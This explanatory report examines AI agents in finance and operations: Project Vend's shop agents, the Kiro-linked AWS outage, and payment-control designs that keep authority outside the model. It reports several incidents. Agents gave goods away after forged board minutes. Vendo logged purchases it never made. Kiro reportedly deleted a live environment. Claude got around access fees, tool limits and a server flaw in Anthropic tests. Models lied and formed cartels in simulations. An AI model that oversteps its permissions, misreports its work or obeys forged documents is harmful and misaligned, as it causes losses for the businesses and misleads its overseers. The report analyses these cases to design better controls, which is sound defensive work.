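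The ratio of eight approvals to one denial doesn't prove that the approver was weak. A good approver at the invoice company would approve about 99% of invoices, because about 99% are correct. Suppose Claudius made 900 requests and the chief executive agent denied 100. It may have denied exactly the right ones if only 100 were unjustified, but if 400 were, it approved at least 300 that it should have stopped. Anthropic did not sort the requests into justified and unjustified, so the specific cases in which both agents went wrong are better evidence than the ratio.

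### What made the shop profitable

Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the second phase went on. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic.

Better tools helped too. The inventory system now showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and payment links let it collect the customer's money before ordering. Anthropic also considers Clothius a success, partly because its work was clearly separate from Claudius's. But it says the chief executive agent "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance", and that the business may have started making money in spite of it.

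These are the judgments of people who ran the project, and no controlled comparison supports them. The models, tools and instructions all changed during the phase, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Even the 80% drop in discounts may have had little to do with the chief executive agent. Anthropic could have learned more by running some of the machines without it.

Still, there is good reason to expect a price check to help more than a second agent. The check introduces a fact from outside the conversation, what a supplier charges, whereas the chief executive agent mostly added another opinion from the same model. At the invoice company, the warehouse's count serves the same purpose as the supplier's price.

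### How the approver came to agree

In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, say they added the chief executive agent because Claudius kept saying yes to customers. They instructed it forcefully to put profit first. By their account, it was strict about margins at first, but then Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and the chief executive agent would agree to an exception. The two agents' views grew closer the longer they talked.

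Petersson hypothesizes that both agents remained helpful assistants underneath their instructions. After hours of conversation, their messages to each other made up most of the text they were working from, and the instructions lost influence. Some mornings, the staff found that the agents had spent the night messaging each other about "eternal transcendence".

The two agents had different titles and conflicting instructions, but Anthropic says they shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. The chief executive agent also seems to have received its information about customers mainly from Claudius, the agent requesting the exception. A model from another developer in the chief executive role would have received the same one-sided account.

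One employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief executive agent proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with one side paying the other if the market price differed. Neither agent objected, so the second approval added nothing. The error came to light only when another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts. The chief executive agent then cancelled the plan.

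Customers could also influence who held the approver's job. When Claudius organized a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organization had backed a suggestion. Claudius accepted this, then confused naming the agent with electing a chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won. The project's overseers had to take back control. In a payment system, an administrator assigns the right to approve, and a clerk's mistaken belief about who the manager is does not change who holds that right.

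### Forged board papers at the Wall Street Journal

Anthropic next let outsiders test the system. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tried a machine in their newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), which To Vima republished in full, describes the experiment. Stern received the goods, stocked the machine and logged its contents. Customers paid on trust because the machine had no locks or sensors.

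The newsroom began with the first version, in which Claudius worked alone on Sonnet 3.7. Claudius followed its rules while only a few people could write to it, but stopped following them once nearly 70 journalists had access. When one of them cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom returned the console.

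After a week, the journalists got the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent. For a while, Claudius rejected price cuts and special orders. Then the reporter Katherine Long gave it a PDF purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a duty to provide fun for the newsroom. She added forged minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive agent's "approval authorities" and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the documents on to the chief executive agent, which accepted them after discussing them with Claudius, and everything became free again.

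As with the forged pump-seal invoice, both agents relied on the same false document. Neither checked it against an independent record, such as a list of the real directors. A person at Andon Labs could have exposed the fraud with one message, but the setup did not require the agents to ask before they accepted a change to their own authority.

Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another possible explanation for Claudius's failure, which is that weeks of conversation had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The model also had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic sells. If the long conversation caused the failure, the invoice company could reduce the risk by starting a new session for each of its roughly 400 invoices a day, but that would not help against a forgery that works on the first attempt.

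### The shop and its successors in 2026

By the time of the founders' interview in 2026, the office shop was running on a newer Sonnet model. Claudius handled daily requests and was less likely to quote prices that were too low, while the chief executive agent ran new projects, such as selling mystery boxes. The two agents were dividing the work more than one was approving the other's decisions. Latent Space quotes Backlund as saying that the old supervision is no longer needed as much.

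The agents could now also buy from Amazon themselves. In one case, the chief executive agent told Claudius not to buy an item that the chief executive agent was going to order itself. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until the purchase was complete. The chief executive agent complained that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders. A chat message is not a preventive control, because it does not hold the transaction until the approver consents.

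*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick Vendo, another purchasing agent from Andon Labs. Vendo rejected a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead, the kind of trick that had worked in the Journal's newsroom. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of orders and wrote in its notes that it had bought items when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the event. Comparing the notes with suppliers' order confirmations would have caught the false entries, but an approver who read only the notes would have missed them.

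*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an agent at Andon Labs' San Francisco store, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna first needed a reminder of the attendance policy it had written. An agent that needs reminding of its own policy could also overlook a $5,000 approval limit, so the payment software should enforce the limit.

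Petersson told Fortune that he doubts people could run the vending machine much better than the agent now does. His company builds such systems, and the article gives no accounts to support the claim. In a separate Anthropic experiment, *Project Deal*, agents represented both buyers and sellers in a one-week office marketplace. The agents negotiated with each other, and neither side supervised the other.

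### How far the shop resembles a payables department

The requests in Project Vend were for discounts and refunds, and often came from people trying to break the system for fun. Most suppliers only want the payment they are owed, and an agent that matches bills with orders has clearer rules to follow. The shop's results therefore cannot be used to estimate an error rate for invoices. They are more informative about deliberate deception, because a fraudster would also try repeatedly and invent documents.

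The sums were also small. The chief executive agent praised Claudius for a day with $408.75 in revenue, about the price of ten of the pump seals. Anthropic had little reason to add expensive safeguards to a snack shop, and it deliberately left out new defences against manipulation. A listed company would have a bank reconciliation, someone responsible for investigating differences, and fixed approval limits. Anthropic's reports describe no regular, independent comparison of the shop's stock and cash with its records.

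Models have also improved since. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average of about $15,500. None of the five leading models ran the shop in 2025. The benchmark scores only the final bank balance, so a high score is little evidence of whether a model would make a good approver.

Newer models may also err in the opposite direction. Latent Space reports that Claude models have lied, avoided paying refunds and joined price cartels in Andon Labs' simulated competitions between agents. At the invoice company, a payables agent with the same tendencies might dispute valid bills to make spending look lower. An approving agent built on the same model and rewarded for the same savings could accept those disputes, and the accounts would then leave out money the company owes.

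## An Amazon outage and agents that inherit human permissions

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, reportedly stopped working for 13 hours in one part of the world. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let an AI agent change the live system without the usual second approval. Amazon blames the outage on an employee's access rights. Companies rely on the same kind of approval to protect their accounting software, though the outage itself had nothing to do with accounting.

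### What the agent changed

The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that AWS launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. According to GeekWire's account of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The environment is roughly the software and settings the service ran on.

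The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon says the disruption affected one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. The region was one of two in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted anything. The claims of a 13-hour outage and a deletion therefore rest on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

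Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, according to the summary of the newspaper's report in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. This time, Kiro was working with an engineer who had broader permissions than lower-ranking staff. AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer, so Kiro had the same permissions and could make the change without approval.

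Amazon told CRN that Kiro by default requests authorization before taking any action. This is a weaker safeguard than approval by a second person, because the engineer who sets the task can also authorize each step and so control the change from start to finish. Even this safeguard may have been off, since a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", as The Decoder reports.

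### Tool failure or misconfigured access

Amazon called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called the AI tools' involvement a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

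The two accounts are largely compatible. The change would have had to wait for approval if the engineer's permissions had been narrower, and the excess permissions would have done no harm if Kiro had chosen a milder repair. Amazon is right that an engineer could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer fixing a live service would probably try something less drastic first. Amazon's claim of coincidence is hard to test because the company has published no figures on how often engineers and agents make such changes.

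The two sides also disagree about a second incident, including where it happened. The newspaper linked it to another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

If a company requires two approvals for a change and the change reaches the live system with none, the control has failed, whether a person or an agent chose the command, so an auditor would not need to settle who was to blame.

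### The approval rules Amazon added

After the outage, AWS introduced what Amazon calls numerous safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", where production is the live system that customers use. This could mean that a colleague must approve each change, or only an engineer's access. In the second case, an engineer with approved access could still pass it to an agent, and nobody else would see what the agent did.

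Amazon's retail business had separate outages in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says only one of them involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

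Accounts of the retail division's response conflict. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews and documentation before changing any of 335 critical systems. If that rule covers every change, it is consistent with Amazon's denial. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one limited to AI-assisted changes, because nobody has to establish whether an engineer used an agent.

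### Why an unapproved change matters for the accounts

None of these reports links the AWS outage to an error in a company's financial statements. The outage matters for financial reporting because approval of system changes is an IT general control, and automated accounting controls depend on it. Companies often disclosed weaknesses in access and change management before they had agents.

Suppose a programmer at the invoice company asks an agent to find out why the matching software keeps holding invoices in euros. The agent runs under the programmer's account, which can change the live system in an emergency. The agent raises the software's tolerance from 2% to 50% to let the invoices through, and the programmer closes the request. If this happens on 1 September and nobody notices before the year ends in December, the software will have checked about 33,000 invoices at the wrong setting.

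The auditor may have tested the software in June and found that it worked, but that result no longer covers the last four months. The company would also have to check whether other changes were made without approval, by comparing the system's change log with the approvals on file. Even if all 33,000 bills are correct, the control gap could still be a material weakness.

### Permissions granted on assumptions about people

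Companies often give employees more access than they use, and count on their restraint. A payables supervisor might have access to change suppliers' bank accounts to cover for an absent colleague, and might use that access six times a year. The company assumes that the supervisor will phone the supplier first, will make one change at a time, and would lose their job over a careless change.

An agent running under the supervisor's account has the same access, but those assumptions may not hold for it. If 300 payments fail because of wrong bank details and the supervisor asks the agent to fix them, it could take replacement account numbers from old emails and change all 300 within an hour. The payment system would record the changes as made by the supervisor.

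Inherited permissions can also defeat dual authorization. Suppose the clerk and the manager both let the same agent work under their accounts. The agent prepares a payment as the clerk and approves it as the manager. The payment passes the system's check for two different users, even though one agent did both steps. The company's risk therefore depends on whether the agent signs in with employees' accounts or its own.

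| How the agent signs in | What it can do | Name in the log | What an access review would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an employee's account | Everything the employee can | The employee's | Permissions that fit the employee's job |
| Under a general service account | Often far more than its task needs | The service account's | Permissions that no job explains |
| Under its own account, limited to one task | Only that task | The agent's | Permissions that someone can compare with the task |

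### What access reviews found in consumer finance

The problem in the table's second row has occurred in real access reviews. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The previous process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. The agents resolved about four in five cases the same day.

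The lender's access management system was designed for employees with defined jobs. It had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so the agents received service accounts with far broader access to live systems than any of their tasks required. Access reviews found permissions that no role justified. They found no misuse by an agent, but the excess access was itself a control failure. Guda and colleagues argue that a company in regulated finance must be able to show that an agent could not have exceeded its mandate. A clean log is not enough, because it shows only that the agent stayed within its mandate.

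The study was written by the people who built the system, covers a single deployment, and doesn't count the excess permissions. It is still useful because ordinary audit work found the problem without an attack. An access review would be less likely to catch an agent that uses an employee's account, since the permissions would match a real job.

Guda and colleagues' remedy is to have software check every action against a list of what the agent's role allows. They acknowledge that this works only if the company has assigned the role correctly. The check would not catch a misconfigured role, which is how Amazon explains its outage.

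### A chain that no single system flags

Even when each agent is limited to one task, several agents together may be able to do what none of them could do alone. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, a paper for the accounting firm PwC, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) describe a technology company with agents in four systems. One agent qualifies sales leads and issues quotes. When a deal closes, a second posts the revenue in the ledger, a third buys outside services needed to fulfil the contract, and a fourth updates the sales staff's commissions. No agent has conflicting access, and the company passes every access review.

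After nine months, internal auditors find 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the company's margin. The agents had posted revenue before the cost of outside services was fully visible, and nobody had reviewed the economics of a whole deal. Suppose a $50,000 contract appears to cost $35,000, leaving a margin of $15,000. Outside services then add $12,000, so the margin falls to $3,000, but the salesperson has already earned an 8% commission of $4,000. If the services belong to December but the ledger records them the following year, the company also overstates its profit for the earlier year by $12,000.

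Acciarri and Sullivan don't name the company or say whether the case is real, and PwC sells advice on such problems, so the story is best read as an illustration. Four human departments following a badly designed commission plan could also have produced these losses, but people who handle the same deals for nine months might notice that the deals lose money. An agent that only updates commissions doesn't need to check the cost of outside services.

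The same thing could happen in purchasing. Suppose a stranger sends the invoice company a supplier registration form, a report on a pump inspection that never took place, and a bill for $4,800. A purchasing agent registers the supplier and creates an order. An agent in the maintenance system reads the report and records the inspection as complete. A payables agent finds that the order, the record of completion and the bill agree, and approves payment. Each agent has performed one duty, but no employee asked for an inspection, and everything the agents relied on came from the stranger.

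### Checking identities and checking transactions

Most companies look for conflicting duties by examining each user's access, often one system at a time. In the pump-inspection example, this check would show three agents with one duty each. To check the whole transaction, a reviewer would trace the $4,800 back to its origin and see whether anyone independent of the supplier had requested or confirmed the work.

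| | Check on each identity | Check on the whole transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this account hold conflicting duties? | Who started, approved and confirmed this payment, and on what evidence? |
| Records needed | Lists of permissions | Linked logs from every system involved |
| Timing | Before the account is used, then at intervals | Before payment, or afterwards on completed payments |
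| Main blind spot | Agents that complete a chain together | Steps that nobody has linked to the transaction |

A company needs both checks, because a transaction check may come too late to recover the money. But the company can't examine every combination of agents in advance. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and many of those combinations will never handle the same payment. Following the payments that occur is more practical, starting with those to new suppliers.

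The transaction check also needs to record which person each agent is acting for. That record shows when one buyer has started both the purchasing agent and the payables agent, which the identity check misses because the two agents have separate duties.

Linking the logs takes work. Guda and colleagues' deployment logged the agents' actions from the start, but nobody could reliably trace them to the applicant's case. The team then modified every tool the agents used so that every action had to carry a case number, which let internal auditors reconstruct the full chain of actions for any case. The invoice company could use the purchase order number, but supplier registration often happens before an order exists, so that step would need a separate link.

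Acciarri and Sullivan also recommend an inventory of all agents, including those that business staff build without telling the IT department. They suggest that companies treat the software that passes work between agents as a critical system, with its own access and change controls, and that companies consider whether it falls within their SOX assessment. The software should be included if changing how it routes work can remove an approval from a payment.

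### Agents that work around restrictions

Both kinds of check assume that an agent uses only the routes the company knows about. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used other routes. In separate cases, it got past a token or fee that restricted access to data, used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

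Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. They came from its own tests and internal use, so they can't be used to estimate how often a payables agent would behave this way. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

An access review lists the permissions a company has granted, so it would not reveal a route that nobody meant to provide. The invoice company could look for such routes in a copy of its payment system that has no connection to the bank. There, it could give the agent an invoice above the agent's approval limit and see whether the agent stops and reports the problem or splits the invoice into two payments.

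## A payment design that keeps authority outside the model

A company does not have to trust an agent to respect its limits if the agent has no power to pay anyone. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose such a design in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*. The agent works out what the company should pay (the inference) and proposes the payment, then separate software applies fixed rules to decide whether to authorize it. Gong and colleagues argue that telling a model to follow company policy is not enough if the model, or the software that runs it, also controls the connection to the bank.

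### One supplier payment through the design

The paper's examples come from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment, but the same steps apply to the invoice company's $4,800 bill for pump seals.

People set the agent's limits first. The directors decide how much risk the company will accept, and a committee approves a mandate, a grant of limited authority. The mandate might let the agent propose payments of up to $5,000 to existing maintenance suppliers until 31 December. The company also registers the agent under its own permanent identity, with a stated purpose and a named employee who is accountable for it.

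When the bill arrives, the agent reads it and fills in a structured form, which the paper calls a financial action intent. The form gives the supplier, bank account, amount, payment method and mandate, and lists the documents and model version the agent used. The agent can attach its reasoning, but it has no effect on the decision.

The control software compares the form with the company's records. It checks the agent's identity, the mandate's expiry date, the amount, the list of approved payees and the sanctions list. It also confirms that the policy version is current and that any required approval exists. The paper writes this step as a function:

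C(*I*, *G*, *A*, *P*, *Q*, *S*, *H*) = permission or refusal, plus a reason code

Here *I* is the proposed payment, *G* links that payment to the registered agent, its owner and the approved risk limits, *A* is the mandate and *P* is the policy version. *Q* records the quality of the inputs, *S* is the current state of balances and limits, and *H* is any human approval.

Routine payments can go through without a person's approval. Large, unusual or ambiguous ones go to an approver who is independent of the mandate's owner. If the software cannot verify something important, such as the sanctions list, it refuses the payment or sends it to a person.

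A payment that passes receives a token, a signed digital permission for that payment alone. The token contains a hash, a short code computed from the form. If anyone alters a field, the form no longer produces the same hash. Before sending the money, the payment software checks that the token is genuine, matches the payment, has not expired and has not been used. If the bank account has changed since the approval, the hash no longer matches and the software does not send the money.

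After the bank confirms the payment, the company looks for evidence that the seals arrived, records the expense and reconciles the ledger with the bank statement. If the seals are missing, the payment stays open as an exception. The record shows how long the exception has been open, when to escalate it and who may write it off.

### Evidence before and after the payment

The design stores two sets of evidence because a bank receipt does not show that anyone authorized the payment, and a record of the authorization does not show that the money moved or the seals arrived.

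| Stored before payment | Stored after payment |
|---|---|
| Agent's identity, owner and mandate | Bank's response and payment reference |
| Source documents and data versions | Fees |
| Policy version, limits, payee and sanctions status | Evidence of delivery |
| Human approvals | Ledger account |
| Rules passed and failed, with the reason code | Reconciliation result and open exceptions |

To replay a decision from June, an auditor loads the saved inputs and the policy version then in force, and runs the rules again without rerunning the model. Replay takes little enough compute that the auditor can check all 100,000 recorded decisions instead of a sample of 25.

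But replay repeats any error in the saved inputs, such as a misread delivery note. The auditor can catch the misreading only by checking the note itself or the warehouse's count.

### What the researchers built and measured

Gong and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on 48 fixed cases, 12 in each of the four financial areas. Each set of 12 had two valid payments, nine attempts to get an unauthorized payment through and one purchase that never arrived. They compared their design with an agent that could pay directly and with one whose own software checked the policy before payment.

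| Result | Direct access | Checks in the agent's software | Separate authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized payments accepted, of 36 | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| Valid payments accepted, of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Undelivered purchases marked complete, of 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Decisions that could be replayed, of 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |

The middle system stopped payments that were too large, used unapproved assets, relied on expired mandates or lacked required approvals. It failed when the policy was out of date, a document contained hostile instructions, or the payment was changed or repeated after the check.

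The test used no language model. The researchers wrote the cases and all three systems, and they say scores of exactly zero or 100% are expected when a design either includes a safeguard or lacks it. The results show that the code does what the design requires, but not how often a real company would lose money under any of the three systems.

Eight valid payments are also too few to show how often the rules would block valid invoices. Even if the eight had been a random sample of the invoice company's bills, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as 25% at 90% confidence.

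In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested a similar fixed check with 14 live models in a simulated bank, using people's recorded attempts to misdirect payments. Under policies that restricted recipients, the models paid someone unapproved in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The check still let 25,370 payments through, so it did not get this result by refusing everything. Uchibeke's company makes the check, which is a reason for some caution, although he has published the data.

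Several parts of Gong and colleagues' design remain untested.

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Structured form, fixed rules, single-use token, second check at payment | Built and tested on the 48 cases |
| Exceptions for undelivered goods | Built and tested on four cases, without following them over time |
| Agent's registration, owner and mandate | Recorded in the prototype, with no test of whether the entries deserve trust |
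| Human approval | The test covered a missing approval, not an approver's judgment |
| Withdrawal of mandates, manual route during an outage, control of rule changes | Proposed |
| Risk limits, validation of the model, internal audit | Left to people |

### Errors that rules stop and errors they cannot judge

Fixed rules work well when the company can state the right answer in advance. A rule can stop a payment to an account that is not on the approved list, or payment of a $48,000 bill under a $5,000 mandate. It can also stop self-approval if the company has recorded which person or agent controls each account. But if an agent raises the $4,800 bill to $4,900, the payment is still within the limit, and only a comparison with the purchase order would reveal the difference.

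A single-use token does not stop the company from paying a duplicate bill. If the supplier invoices the same delivery twice under different numbers, the agent submits two forms and each can receive its own token, so the company still needs the fixed rule that compares billed quantities with the warehouse's count.

Such a rule depends on the warehouse's record being accurate. If an employee signs for 120 seals that never came, the order, receipt and invoice agree and the software approves the payment. Gong and colleagues separate facts that software can enforce, such as a limit, from claims that it can only attribute to whoever made them. A confirmation of delivery is such a claim. The token proves that the company authorized the payment, and the signature proves that someone confirmed the delivery, but neither proves that the seals arrived.

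In the four test cases with missing deliveries, the system kept the purchase open, but the payment had already gone out. For ordinary supplier bills, it would be safer to require the warehouse's count before the software issues a token.

Accounting estimates are harder still to control with rules. Suppose the agent estimates that the company owes $2.4 million for December work that suppliers have not yet billed, and the right figure is $3 million. A rule can require the controller's approval, or flag an estimate more than 20% below last year's, but it cannot detect that the agent has overlooked a large repair. Managers have to judge that in a management review, the type of control that larger companies already report as failing most often.

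### Whether the design needs a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that no single participant can secretly change. In the proposed design, a program on the blockchain, called a smart contract, could check the token and mark it as used in the same step as the payment. Other organizations could then confirm the payment without relying on the company's records.

Gong and colleagues examined 1,700 public transactions linked to x402, a system that lets software pay for online services, but did not use the payment design to pay suppliers. Of these transactions, 1,193 met their definition of an authorized payment. These totalled about $471, with a median of 10 cents. An outsider could verify the paying and receiving addresses, the amount, the order of transactions and whether each payment succeeded. The public record did not show who had given the mandate, whether an agent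 had started the payment, whether the service arrived or how anyone accounted for the payment.

For the invoice company, an ordinary ledger with restricted access would probably be enough. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a blockchain is less useful when one institution controls all the relevant systems. The company also pays through a bank, whose statement is already an outside record of each payment. Single-use tokens don't require a blockchain either. *APEX* (2026) describes a working prototype that combines them with expiry times, spending limits and event logs in a system modelled on conventional bank payments.

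An ordinary ledger leaves the company dependent on the ledger's administrators. Someone who can edit both the payment rules and the evidence could change the record of what the rules were at an earlier date. The company can reduce this risk by linking each log entry to the previous one with a hash and regularly giving the latest hash to its auditor. If anyone later changed those entries, the log would no longer match the auditor's hash. A blockchain makes more sense when several companies need a common record and none trusts another to keep it, but it makes mistaken payments harder to reverse.

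### Payments outside the system and bad policies

The stored evidence cannot show that every payment went through the system, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. If the bank statement lists 100,040 payments and the evidence store has 100,000, the company must explain the other 40. Some may be legitimate manual payments made during an outage. But this comparison covers only bank accounts the company knows about, and it would not reveal a contract that someone signed without making a payment.

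Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a similar system with eight fixed checks, including a review of the first payment to a new recipient. Wang states that the system's guarantee fails if an agent can reach the payment function without passing the checks. The target is for the system to block, or refer to a person, no more than 5% of legitimate requests. At the invoice company, that could mean 5,000 invoices a year, or 20 per working day. Wang describes how to test whether the system meets the target but reports no results.

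The rules may also be wrong. Suppose the policy lets the agent pay any approved supplier up to $5,000 without a delivery receipt. The software could apply this policy correctly to 60,000 invoices, and a replay would confirm every decision, even though the company had paid for goods it never received. Gong and colleagues therefore leave it to independent auditors and the people who approve a policy to judge whether it is sound.

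### Who may change the rules

When fixed rules approve payments, segregation of duties depends on who can change those rules. Raising the approval limit from $5,000 to $50,000 takes one edit but affects every later payment. An employee who can make that edit and also submit invoices can therefore authorize their own invoices without appearing as an approver.

Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, state a formal rule for this problem. ContextNest is a system for managing the documents that agents read, such as a payment policy. For any version *v* of a document, whoever moves it from draft to published must be someone other than its author:

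approver(*v*) ≠ author(*v*)

The rule applies even to an author senior enough to approve other people's work. The software enforces it when a document's status changes, so a faulty user interface cannot bypass it.

ContextNest's approval rule is clear, but it is off by default, and other developers can leave it out of their versions of the system. ContextNest records only one author per document version, so if two people write a payment policy together, the one whose name is missing could approve it. The system also does not establish who controls an agent. A policy that one agent drafts and another publishes satisfies the rule, even if one administrator controls both agents or their shared model makes them overlook the same flaw. The published experiments test how well agents find current documents, not whether the approval rule works.

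*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) goes further and bars agents from publishing any rule that governs them. An agent may draft a rule, but a person has to put it into force. *Provable Authority* (2026), a vendor's payment design, applies the same principle and describes an agent as "a subject of authority, not a source of it".

Even with this division, an approver can miss the effect of a change. Lee and Lee tested 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement, six of which only moved a data field to a different sensitivity class. All six changed what the agreement allowed, but a program that compared the old and new policy texts flagged none of them because the text was identical. The invoice company would have the same problem if its rules treated "new" and "established" suppliers differently. Relabelling a supplier would change which checks apply, so the company should review label changes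 as strictly as rule changes.

Approvers also have limited time. If agents propose 60 rule changes a week and two people can each review 20 properly, the backlog grows by 20 a week, and the reviewers will be tempted to approve changes unread. Lee and Lee suggest capping how many risky changes each reviewer handles and publishing the length of the queue. The company could also limit how many changes its agents may propose.

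COSO does not specify whether the parties who approve configuration changes must be people. But a US government security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement changes to the systems an organization selects. It also suggests rotating the duty to reduce collusion. Gong and colleagues would add more approvers and a waiting period before a large increase in a limit takes effect. They note that these measures prove only that the designated people agreed to the change, and that whoever can upgrade the control software may hold more power than any ordinary approver.

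At the invoice company, the people who can change the payment rules should therefore not submit invoices, maintain the supplier file or reconcile the bank account. Internal audit should receive a record of every change directly from the system.
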